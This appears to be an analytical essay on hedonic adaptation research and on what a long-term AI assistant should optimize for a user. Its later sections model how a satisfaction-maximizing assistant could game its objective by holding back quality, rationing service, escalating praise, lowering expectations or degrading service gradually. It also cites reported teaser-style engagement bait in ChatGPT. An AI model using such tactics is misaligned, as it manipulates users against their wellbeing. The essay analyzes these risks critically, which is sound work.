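# Hedonic adaptation and what long-term AI assistants should optimize for

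## What it means to serve a user over months

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the feelings that a lasting change, good or bad, first produced. It matters for the design of AI assistants because people now use them over long periods. More than a billion people use stand-alone AI systems each month, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues note in *Positive Alignment* (2026). A long-horizon assistant serves the same person over months or years and can adjust to them. If the pleasure of having the assistant fades, and if the user's wants shift with what it provides, then an assistant built to maximize that user's satisfaction might not leave them better off and could leave them worse off.

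Adjusting an assistant to its user doesn't require retraining the underlying model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in a trial where 992 people discussed relationship problems with an assistant on five consecutive days. For one group, they gave the model a running summary of the earlier conversations before each new one. For another, they gave it a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a comparison group talked to a model that had neither. People's sense of how competent, useful and close the assistant was changed over the five days, but mostly through repeated use, whichever version they had. Five days is a short time, but the result suggests that long contact may change a user's relationship with an assistant even if it remembers nothing about them.

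Ruth, a hypothetical user, starts using an assistant in January to draft reports for work. Soon she also plans her weeks with it and talks to it for company on most evenings. She uses it every day for a year and gives it top marks whenever the app asks for a rating. Talking to it for company makes her a little unusual. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the most common uses were practical guidance, information and writing, at roughly a quarter each, while relationships and personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages.

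Ruth's ratings are limited evidence of whether the assistant has been good for her. Judging that means comparing her year with how the same year would have gone without the assistant, or with one of a different design, and nobody can observe that other year. Researchers can approximate the comparison for groups by randomly assigning people to have an assistant or go without, but they cannot do this for Ruth alone. Anyone making the comparison also has to decide first which aspects of the two years to compare.

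### What "satisfaction" runs together

A user's momentary pleasure is different from her approval of a reply. Momentary pleasure is how good she feels while something is happening, and researchers usually measure it by asking people at intervals during the day. Approval is a judgment about a piece of text. She may approve of a correct answer about her taxes that gave her no pleasure, or enjoy a flattering answer that she would rate lower the next morning. When she presses a thumbs-up button, she reports her approval of the reply, which doesn't show how the rest of her evening went.

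Life satisfaction is a user's judgment of her life as a whole, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. She can sincerely rate an assistant five stars and her life four out of ten.

A user's wellbeing is how well her life is going for her. Philosophers use the word for whatever is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to good as a means to something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Many psychologists who study happiness seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is content with it, which would make life satisfaction and wellbeing nearly the same. Many philosophers reject that view. Discomfort can also be part of a good life. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an athlete who feels intense discomfort in the gym, along with pride and joy at a personal record. An assistant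 that spared its user all such discomfort would score well on momentary pleasure but might not serve her well.

### Three theories of what is good for a person

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is only the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure counts for its intensity and duration. To judge Ruth's year, a hedonist would compare how she felt across all her waking hours, including those away from the screen, with how she would otherwise have felt. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your noticing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake because we want to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them. Ruth's evenings raise a milder form of this worry, because a hedonist who knows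 that she feels befriended doesn't need to ask whether anybody is there. Hedonists can answer that our attachment to real friends and real work may be justified by the pleasure it brings, since people who pursue pleasure directly tend to find less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open.

On a desire theory, what counts is whether Ruth gets what she wants, whatever she feels when she gets it. On the crudest version, her daily use is close to proof of benefit, because she wanted the assistant every day and had it every day. Derek Parfit's case of addiction is an objection to this version. He imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself each morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. An addict fulfills one more strong desire every day, but hardly anyone thinks this improves the addict's life.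 Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of a life as a whole, which in Ruth's case means asking what sort of year she had hoped for. Others ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes ideal preferences, formed with full information and time to think, from preferences revealed by behavior. It warns that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences may serve a user's short-term goals at the expense of long-term wellbeing. Over a year, the assistant may also help to form Ruth's wishes, and it is then unclear whether to judge the year by what she wanted in January or in December.

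Objective list theorists name several things, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better even for someone who does not much want or enjoy them. They would judge Ruth's year by what she has learned, how well she now writes, and which friends she still sees. Critics object to anyone drawing up such a list for other people, and it does sound elitist to tell Ruth that a year she loved was a poor one. Some theorists reply with a hybrid view, in which friendship benefits her only if she also enjoys or wants it. Others add autonomy, the informed and reflective running of one's own life, to the list. A theory of wellbeing can imply that Ruth would be better off with more friends, but it takes a separate argument to show that her assistant, or anyone else, may push her to make them.

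Suppose Ruth felt fine all year, wanted every session with her assistant and lost touch with two old friends. Hedonists could call that a good year, and so could simple desire theorists. Most objective list theorists would count the lost friends against it. More data about Ruth would not settle that disagreement, so a developer who says an assistant improves wellbeing has already taken a side, perhaps without noticing. Gabriel and colleagues ask developers to state which conception of wellbeing they mean, which seems a reasonable minimum.

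### Rewards, proxies and how far ahead a system looks

Training an AI system uses a reward, a number attached to the system's behavior, to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The objective is the quantity that training pushes upward, such as total reward over some period. Because developers can't measure Ruth's wellbeing directly, they have to base the reward on a proxy, something measurable that they hope will rise and fall with her wellbeing, such as her ratings, her messages, or her answers to a survey. A proxy that relates closely to what it stands for has high construct validity. Plausible proxies often turn out to have low construct validity. Health is an example for people late in life. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in how such people rated their wellbeing.

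Even a fair proxy can become misleading once a system optimizes it. In 2016, Clark and Amodei described an experiment in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game and earned reward for hitting targets along the course. The designers meant it to finish the race, but it scored higher by circling a loop of targets over and over.

The optimization horizon is how far ahead a system counts rewards when it chooses what to do. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer, "They're probably just busy," is mostly fine on any single evening, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. In an invented example, the comforting answer earns 5 points of reward every week, while a candid answer earns 2 in the first week and 6 in each week after that. A system that counts only the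 current week picks the comforting answer, by 5 points to 2. The two answers tie at 20 points over four weeks, and a system that counts five weeks picks the candid one, by 26 to 25.

Longer horizons are hard to build, though. If Ruth is happier in December, it is hard to tell which of several thousand replies helped. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem, and Anderson and colleagues argue that it pushes training back toward plentiful, immediate signals. A long horizon also does not fix a bad proxy, since a system that looked a year ahead but counted only Ruth's visits would plan to keep her visiting all year.

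In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It admitted that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said it was working on measures of long-term usefulness. Retention, the industry's word for whether users keep coming back over weeks or months, covers a longer period than a click. But Ruth's retention would be perfect whether she came back because the assistant was useful or because she no longer had anyone else to ask.

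### What "degrades wellbeing" could mean

People who say that assistants harm wellbeing may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

The mildest outcome is that there is no lasting gain. Ruth likes the assistant, but her life goes about as well as it would have without it. Testing for this requires a comparison group and a measurement taken some time after the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that had both. In it, 2,302 UK adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with health, career or a relationship, while a control group discussed hobbies. Three quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. Wellbeing in the advice group was slightly lower than in the hobby group straight after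 the conversation, and two to three weeks later the groups did not differ. So people can act on an assistant's advice in large numbers without being measurably better off. The trial is weaker evidence about Ruth, because it tested one conversation rather than a year of them. The control group also talked to the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have compared with people who talked to nobody.

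Displacement is the harm an activity does by taking time from better ones. Ruth's conversations could all be excellent and still keep her from a dinner with friends, so researchers have to measure the rest of her life as well as the chats. Zhao and colleagues did this by recruiting 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used it chiefly for productivity, and blocking their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a small shift), and had more contact with people in person. Some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. An objective list theorist could still count the missing company as a loss,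 while a hedonist might not, since mood didn't change. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users probably stayed out, which matters for someone like Ruth.

The gravest claim is direct harm, meaning that the replies themselves make Ruth worse off, for example by feeding a false belief or keeping her coming back for reassurance. From outside it looks much like displacement, since either could explain why a heavy user is doing badly. The cleanest test would hold constant the time people spend with the assistant and vary what it says. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tried to separate the two statistically. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversation with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social use of the chatbots was associated with less in-person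 time with people, which was in turn associated with lower wellbeing. Once the researchers took in-person time into account, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was small and not statistically significant. That pattern favors displacement, but the researchers didn't assign users to chat more or less, and they measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same follow-up survey, so people may chat more because they have less company.

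Averages can also hide direct harm, because a few people in serious trouble barely move the mean of a large group. Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted the people whose answers worsened enough between the two sessions to cross a clinical screening threshold for depression or anxiety. Roughly 6 to 8% did, at similar rates in the advice and hobby groups. Without the hobby group, a reader could easily have blamed the advice for all of these cases.

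### Three candidate targets

The three main candidates for what Ruth's assistant should optimize are engagement, reflective endorsement and capability. Engagement is what users do with a system and its items, such as clicks, replies and time spent. For Ruth, it is the log of her daily sessions. Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of an outcome or influence after informed and unhurried thought. Ruth would have to look back over the year, knowing the facts about it, and say whether she is glad it went that way and glad of how the assistant influenced her. Capability is what a person is really able to do or be, whether or not they choose to. For Ruth, it means being able to write one of those reports without help if she had to, and having a friend she could ring on an evening when she would rather not talk to a machine.

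## How feelings fade, and when they do not

Whichever target a developer picks for Ruth's assistant, the benefit has to last, and psychologists long suspected that very few benefits do. The best-known account of why is Brickman and Campbell's *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971). They proposed that an experience feels good when it exceeds a person's reference level, the quality she has come to expect, and bad when it falls short. Each experience also pulls the reference level toward itself, so the good feeling wears off and she drifts back to neutral. They called this the hedonic treadmill. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, quote their odd conclusion that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", since almost anything would exceed that person's expectations.

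Seven years later, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) provided the evidence that made the idea famous. The study surveyed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralyzed in accidents within the past year, and a comparison group of 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend (3.33 against 3.82).

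Many people took these figures to mean that everyone returns to a baseline, but the accident victims hadn't. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) calculates from the original data that they were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large gap. The original researchers had stressed that the victims scored above the midpoint of the scale, but that shows only that they weren't miserable, not that they had recovered. With groups of 22, a study can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a real gain among the winners. Nobody had measured any of these people beforehand, so the accident victims may have started out happier than average, for instance if outgoing people take more physical risks.

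### Following the same people for years

A panel study avoids most of these problems by interviewing the same large sample every year, so researchers have people's answers from before and after an event. Disability provides the clearest evidence against the hedonic treadmill. Diener and colleagues describe an analysis by Lucas of two national panels, which followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Life satisfaction dropped and showed very little recovery. Among people with a certified disability of 100%, it was 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level.

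People also seem to adapt little to unemployment. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used twenty years of a German panel, with more than 130,000 yearly interviews, to compare each person's life satisfaction in the first year out of work with the same person's after longer spells. Men were barely more satisfied in later years than in the first. Women showed some recovery after four years, but few women in the sample stayed unemployed that long. Because the comparison held income and health constant, lost income can't explain the result.

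People did adapt to marriage. In the same data, life satisfaction started to rise before the wedding, peaked around it and then returned to its earlier level. Having a child gave women a short lift, but by the time the child was two or three, the effect was negative for both parents. For marriage, however, Luhmann and Intelisano point to a study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas that added a matched group of unmarried people, whose satisfaction drifted downward over the same years. Married people had returned to their starting level but were still better off than they would probably have been unmarried. Similarly, if Ruth is as satisfied in December as in January, her assistant may have done nothing for her, or it may have prevented a decline.

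Researchers disagree about whether people fully recover from divorce and widowhood. Diener and colleagues report lasting losses after both, with widows taking about eight years to mostly recover. Clark and colleagues find complete recovery from both, with most of the effect of widowhood gone after two years. The two teams share two members and used the same German panel, so the difference probably lies in the method, possibly because Clark and colleagues analyzed the run-up to an event separately from its aftermath. The unhappy last years of a marriage then count toward the "normal" level that a divorced person has to regain, which makes that level easier to reach. A later analysis of the panel, *Is Divorce More Painful When Couples Have Children?*, also found full recovery on average, after an initial drop of about 0.37 standard deviations. The drop was more than twice as large for people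 with children at home.

Individuals vary widely around these averages. In the German marriage data, some people were still happier many years after the wedding and others were lastingly less happy, and the two groups roughly canceled out. After 17 years, about a quarter of a German sample had a significantly different level of life satisfaction from when they began. Experience with hardship doesn't always make people more resilient. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* found that life satisfaction held steady through a second and third loss and then fell with the fourth, fifth and sixth.

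### Satisfaction can outlast the feeling

Most of the panel results above rest on one question about satisfaction with life as a whole, but life events affect feelings differently. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) pooled 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events, including marriage, bereavement, unemployment and retirement. Most events had stronger and more consistent effects on how people judged their lives than on how they felt.

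Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, measured life satisfaction and feelings in an Australian panel that began with almost 14,000 people. They followed eighteen kinds of event and separated the effect of each from the others, because a person who loses a job may also move house or split up with a partner. Any lift in feelings from a good event was gone within two years, but a financial windfall and retirement continued to raise life satisfaction. Separation, serious illness or injury, and major financial loss lowered both measures, and the damage did not fade over the few years the analysis covered. Promotion at work, which people work hard to get, had little if any effect of its own.

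Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players in 2016, at least five years after the draws. Just over 400 had won 1.5 million kronor or more. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that these big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, even ten years later. Most still had a good part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. The big winners also said they were slightly happier, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Lindqvist suggests that people answer questions about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and questions about satisfaction based on whether they have what they think they can ask of life.

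The good feelings from a welcome change usually fade within two years, and the extra life satisfaction from marriage or a child fades within a few years. Recovery from bereavement tends to be slower, and people may never fully recover from long unemployment or severe disability. None of these panels tracked people who had acquired an AI assistant. For most users, getting one is a smaller change than getting married, so the pleasure will probably not last longer. A practical benefit, such as shorter working days, might still raise life satisfaction years later, as practical benefits seem to have done for the Swedish winners.

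### Two ways for a feeling to fade

Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, separated two processes that look alike from outside. One is the shift in reference level that Brickman and Campbell had described. In the version that Luhmann and Intelisano set out, it takes two lines:

new reference level = *a* × latest experience + (1 − *a*) × old reference level

feeling = *c* + *f*(experience − reference level)

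Here *a* is the speed of adaptation, between 0 and 1, *f* turns the gap between experience and expectation into a feeling, and *c* is how good or bad the experience is regardless of what came before. Suppose the quality of Ruth's evenings has long been 5, so she expects 5, and the assistant raises it to 8. Let *a* be one half, *c* be zero, and the feeling equal the gap. Her first evening feels like +3, the next like +1.5 and the one after like +0.75. If the service then shuts down and quality returns to 5, an evening that used to feel neutral feels like −2.6. The same arithmetic applies, with the signs reversed, to someone who has learned to expect little.

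The other process is desensitization, in which *f* itself gets flatter and the person responds less to differences of any size. A desensitized Ruth would also stop enjoying the assistant, but she wouldn't much mind losing it. Her ratings while she has the assistant could be the same under either process, so only a change in quality would show which one had occurred.

If *c* is above zero, part of the pleasure never fades. *Is Happiness Relative?* also argues against the whole treadmill idea. Contentment may depend on comparison with a standard, but how people feel also depends on whether they meet basic needs, and those needs don't adjust to every condition. That would help explain why disability and perhaps isolation keep hurting.

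The Hedonic Adaptation Prevention Model, which Luhmann and Intelisano also describe, predicts that variety and appreciation slow the fading. For example, someone who spends a pay raise on many different things takes longer to get used to it than someone who spends it only on restaurant dinners and soon comes to expect them. One short longitudinal study gave the model initial support.

### Satiation and the value of a break

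Satiation is the drop in enjoyment from repeating the same experience. Unlike the happiness that fades after a wedding, this enjoyment returns after a break. In *Variety in a Meal Enhances Food Intake in Man*, Rolls, Rowe and colleagues (1981) found that people ate about a third more when their sandwiches came with four different fillings than when they all had the same one. People given a single filling stopped while they still had room for more, so fullness alone didn't explain why they stopped.

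The時間 between repeats affects how quickly people tire of a pleasure. In *Long-Term Habituation to Food in Obese and Nonobese Women* (2011), Epstein, Carr and colleagues served 32 women the same macaroni and cheese five times, either on consecutive days or once a week. The women who had it daily tired of it faster and ate less. In *Give It Up* (2013), Quoidbach and Dunn had people eat chocolate in the laboratory twice, a week apart. Those who had gone without chocolate in between enjoyed the second piece more than those who had eaten as much as they liked.

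People tire of music in a similar way, and memory affects how quickly their enjoyment recovers. Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *Variety Amnesia*, had people listen to a song repeatedly until they enjoyed it less. Later, participants enjoyed the song more if they first recalled the other music they had heard in the meantime. People seem to stay tired of something partly because they forget what else they have done since.

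Nelson and Meyvis (2008), in *Interrupted Consumption*, found that people enjoyed a massage more when it had a short break in the middle. Breaks made an annoying noise worse, presumably because people had started to get used to it and then had to start again. Yet people tended to ask for breaks from unpleasant experiences and not from pleasant ones. An assistant that gave Ruth exactly the schedule she asked for could therefore reduce her enjoyment.

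People can overestimate how much enjoyment fades with repetition. In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), O'Brien found that people who repeated an experience, such as a visit to the same museum exhibit, enjoyed it more than others predicted, partly because they noticed things they had missed. People probably also tire more slowly of a conversation partner who says something different every evening than of a song.

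### Why feelings might follow change

Rayo and Becker offered an evolutionary explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). In their model, people use happiness to compare options, but feelings can only get so good or so bad, and people can't detect very small differences in them. Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she notices differences of one point or more. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 100 baskets, one point stands for ten baskets, and she can't feel the difference between 52 and 58. If this year's harvest will realistically be between 50 and 60 baskets, it is better for the full scale to cover only that range. Then 52 and 58 are six points apart, and she will work for the larger harvest.

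The scale has to shift when circumstances change. Once realistic harvests range from 60 to 70, a harvest of 60 is the worst she can expect instead of the best, and her average happiness stays the same even though she is eating better. This explains how adaptation could be useful to an animal that has to make choices. But the simplest version of the theory predicts too much adaptation in humans, since it implies that people should adapt to disability as well.

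Prediction errors offer one explanation of how feelings fade within minutes. A reward prediction error is the difference between what a person gets and what she expected. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being*, had 26 people choose repeatedly between a sure sum and a gamble, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. A weighted sum of recent sure rewards, expectations and prediction errors explained their answers, with older rounds counting for less. Their total winnings did not explain the answers. The pattern held among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones.

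A gamble with an even chance of $2 or nothing is worth $1 on average, so winning gives a prediction error of +1 and losing gives −1. If the same player received $2 every time, she would come to expect it and the error would shrink to zero. In the model, expecting a good outcome also improves mood, so a reliable reward would keep some of its effect. But a few minutes of small gambles are very different from a year with an assistant, and the experiment can't show that the same process drives the slow changes in the panel studies.

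### Wanting without liking

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually change together, so a diner who is tired of macaroni stops asking for it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, with colleagues, spent decades showing that one can change without the other. To measure liking separately from what an animal would work for, they used rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do.

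In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain regions usually associated with reward. The rats no longer wanted food and would have starved beside a full bowl, but they still liked sugar and licked their lips at it as normal. In *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward* (2000), Wyvell and Berridge increased wanting without increasing liking. They raised dopamine activity in one of those regions with a small injection of amphetamine. When a signal for sugar appeared, the rats pressed a lever for sugar far more than usual, but their faces showed no more pleasure in the taste.

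Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on this split between wanting and liking. They argued that repeated drug use makes the wanting system increasingly responsive to the drug and its cues, while the pleasure stays the same or declines, so an addict can crave the drug intensely without expecting to enjoy it much. This is the strongest evidence that wanting can persist or grow as liking falls, but it mostly concerns drugs.

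In a milder human case, Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010), in *Lusting While Loathing*, kept some people from winning a prize. These people were then willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away once they had it. The difficulty for Ruth's developer doesn't depend on chatbots acting on the brain like amphetamine. Her return each evening is evidence that she wants the assistant, but the developer can't tell from the log of her visits whether she still likes it.

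### Whether the feeling changed or the rating did

Nearly all the human evidence on adaptation comes from people rating their own feelings, and they may come to use the rating scale differently. Suppose Ruth rates a pleasant evening with her assistant an 8 in January. By December she has had several better ones, and she rates an equally pleasant evening a 6. Her feelings haven't faded, but a researcher would record adaptation. Psychologists call this scale recalibration. It differs from a shift in reference level, in which the evening actually feels less pleasant.

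Recalibration does happen. In *What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?* (2005), Ubel, Jankovic and colleagues asked people to rate their health on scales whose top was described in different ways, such as perfect health for a 20-year-old. The ratings changed with the wording, which suggests that older people had been judging their health against a standard for their age. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found that people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated their quality of life about as high as people whose colostomy had been reversed. But the former patients said they would give up more of their remaining life to avoid having a colostomy than the current patients would. Either life with a colostomy is worse than current patients' ratings indicate, or former patients remember it as worse than it was.

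Some findings are hard to explain by recalibration. The women who had macaroni every day ate less of it, which is a change in behavior rather than in a rating. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, asked 49 kidney patients and 49 healthy people to report their moods at random moments for a week, and found that the two groups' moods were about equal. Momentary reports avoid errors of memory and don't require people to judge their lives as a whole, although the patients could still have been using the mood scale differently from the healthy people.

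The objection also weakens claims of complete adaptation more than findings of lasting loss. If disabled people lower their standard for a good life, their ratings should recover even when their lives don't feel any better, so a return to the old rating is what recalibration would produce. In the panel studies, the ratings stayed low anyway, so the true loss may be larger than the 1.20 standard deviations that Lucas measured.

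Researchers sometimes check whether a person's standard has changed by asking them to rate an earlier period again by today's standard. In December, Ruth could rate January again. If she now gave a 6 to evenings she had called an 8, her standard might have changed, or she might have forgotten what January was like. Researchers could avoid the scale by asking her to choose between spending a real evening with the assistant and spending it some other way, but her choice would reflect what she wants as well as what she likes.

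## What a satisfaction-maximizing system does when pleasure fades

Suppose each evening's rating measured Ruth's satisfaction perfectly, and the developer trained her assistant to maximize the total. If her satisfaction depends on what she has come to expect, this objective rewards some odd behavior, as a small model shows.

### Satisfaction as a gap

Take the earlier reference-level formula in its barest form, where only the gap counts. Felt satisfaction (*s*) is then the quality Ruth gets (*q*) minus her reference level (*r*):

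*s* = *q* − *r*

As before, *r* moves a fraction *a* of the way toward *q* after each period. *Subjective functions* (2025) offers some support for this starting point, since it interprets Rutledge and colleagues' gambling results as a sign that people value gaps like the one between *q* and *r* for their own sake.

Let *a* be 0.5, let *r* start at 0, and suppose the assistant can raise quality from 0 to 10. If it does so all at once, satisfaction is 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If it raises quality by 1 each period, satisfaction starts at 1, 1.5 and 1.75, reaches almost 2 by the tenth period and then fades, also for a total of 20.

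The totals match because *r* moves by *a* × *s* each period, so total satisfaction equals the total movement in *r* divided by *a*. That is 10 / 0.5 = 20 for every route that leaves Ruth accustomed to a quality of 10. A system that maximized the plain sum would have no reason to prefer either route, but Ruth would, because over the first ten periods she gets 100 points of quality on the fast route and 55 on the slow one. If quality means getting her reports right, the slow route gives her nine periods of worse reports.

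### When holding back pays

Ratings may not rise in proportion to feelings, if only because rating scales have a maximum. Suppose Ruth's rating is the square root of *s*, so a pleasure four times as strong gets only twice the rating.

| Release of quality | Quality over ten periods | Total satisfaction | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 20 | 10.8 |
| One point a period | 55 | 20 | 16.8 |

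Slow release now scores much higher, so the objective gives the system an incentive to withhold quality it could have delivered on the first day. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real assistant. They also depend on assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The curvature of the rating matters most. A square root favors many small pleasures over one big one, but if the rating were the square of *s*, the single jump would score about 133 and the small pleasures about 35.

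In the model, quality also affects ratings only through the gap between it and Ruth's expectations, although part of a pleasure may never fade. Suppose each point of quality adds a fixed amount to every rating, whatever Ruth expects. Slow release forgoes 45 points of quality to gain about 6 points of rating, so it does worse than the single jump once that amount exceeds about 0.13. Smaller delays remain worthwhile at higher amounts, and holding back one point for one period still raises the total rating until the amount reaches about 0.21.

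Slow release overtakes immediate delivery in total satisfaction only in the eighth period, so a system that counted seven periods or fewer would choose to deliver everything at once. A longer horizon favored the candid answer in the example of the ambiguous romance, but here it favors holding back. The credit-assignment problem makes long horizons hard to build, which happens to give Ruth some protection from a system that would hold back.

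She also has to be unaware of what she is missing. If a friend shows her a rival assistant that delivers 10 today, she may come to expect 10 before her own assistant provides it, or she may switch.

In March 2026, ChatGPT appeared to withhold information in some answers. MediaCat UK, a trade publication, described an answer about a haircut that ended by hinting at "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts". On March 16, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced an update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing". The teasers probably came from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation, rather than from training on user satisfaction. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports 450 runs of a question about raking a yard, which had often drawn teasers on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt, the models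 produced none. On the website, several models had also started and stopped using teasers at about the same time, which suggests that someone had changed an instruction. Training could still have left the models prone to the habit, as the post acknowledges.

### Other ways to raise the score

A system can also raise the score with novelty. Ruth has no expectations about a feature she has never seen, so her reference level for it starts near zero and nearly all of its quality counts as a gain. Ying, Jing and colleagues (2016), in *As time goes by ... maintaining longitudinal satisfaction*, surveyed smartphone owners in China and found that features that vary helped sustain satisfaction. Novelty is good for Ruth when it is useful, such as when the assistant starts teaching her to make charts for her reports. But a new cartoon voice could raise her ratings just as much for a few evenings.

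Escalation means continual improvement. To hold Ruth's satisfaction at 2, quality has to rise by 1 every period, because the steady gap equals the rise per period divided by *a*. An assistant can do this for a while through real improvements, which benefit her. Once it runs out of them, the same objective would reward it for escalating something easier to increase, such as praise.

Rationing makes Ruth miss the service so that she enjoys its return. Say she is used to a quality of 10 and the assistant drops to 5 for one evening. She feels −5 that night, then +2.5, +1.25 and so on once the old quality returns. The gains add up to +5, which only cancels the loss. But if the app doesn't ask for a rating on the bad evening, the −5 never enters the data, and the dip looks like a success. Rationing can still be good for her if the problem is satiation, since people who gave up chocolate for a week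 enjoyed it more afterward. That also depends on whether she has a good use for the free evening.

The assistant could also lower Ruth's expectations directly. If it persuades her to expect 5 while it still delivers 10, she feels +5, +2.5 and so on, for a total of 10, with no loss of quality. Gregory (2026), in *Take in Your Hen*, recalls a children's story about a woman who finds her house too small. A wise old man tells her to bring in her hen, then her goat, her pig and her cow. When she turns them all out, the same house feels huge. Lowering expectations is sometimes just being honest, because an assistant that admits it is bad at citations helps Ruth decide when to check them. But an assistant that understates its abilities would keep her from using help that was available.

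Expectations can also fall because the service gets worse. *Social Attention and the Provider's Dilemma* (2010) models users who adapt to added inconvenience. If they adapt completely between changes, each new inconvenience is no more likely to drive them away than the last. The reference-level model gives a similar result. Suppose Ruth would cancel after any evening that fell more than 3 points below her expectations. A sudden drop from 10 to 0 would make her cancel, but the provider could keep her by lowering quality one point per period, because the shortfall would never reach 2.

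*Managing Retention in Service Relationships* (Aflaki and Popescu, 2014) provides some theoretical evidence against constant manipulation of this kind. It models a firm that adjusts its service to keep a customer over repeated contracts. The firm could gain by managing expectations at the beginning, but varying the service in the long run was not optimal. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, made steady service best in more cases. The exception was when satisfying experiences stood out more to the customer than disappointing ones; the firm then did best to keep varying its service.

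### Resting what the user is tired of

Satiation gives a system a more benign reason to hold something back. Engineers often treat recommendation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. In a recommender, each machine, or "arm", is an item or type of item, and the reward is the user's enjoyment. Standard algorithms assume that an arm's average reward never changes, but a listener enjoys a song less by its tenth play in a row.

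Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let the payout fall with use and recover with rest. Apart from random noise, the model has two lines:

satiation = *γ* × (previous satiation + 1 if the item was just played)

enjoyment = *b* − *λ* × satiation

Here *b* is how much the user enjoys the item when she isn't tired of it, *γ* is the share of her tiredness that carries over to the next period, and *λ* is how much that tiredness reduces her enjoyment.

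A greedy algorithm always plays whatever is most enjoyable right now, which can lower total enjoyment. In a scaled version of the paper's example with three plays, song A is worth 23 when fresh, with *γ* at 0.5 and *λ* at 4, and song B is worth 20. The greedy algorithm plays A twice, for 23 and 21, and by the third play the two songs tie at 20, so it earns 64. Playing A, B, A earns 23 + 20 + 22 = 65, because playing B second gives up 1 point but lets A recover to 22 for the third play.

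When all the items are equally good and tire the user equally fast, Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm is optimal and cycles through them. Otherwise the system has to plan ahead, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In a simulation with five items, finding the best sequence of 30 plays took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 plays took under two seconds and produced about as much reward.

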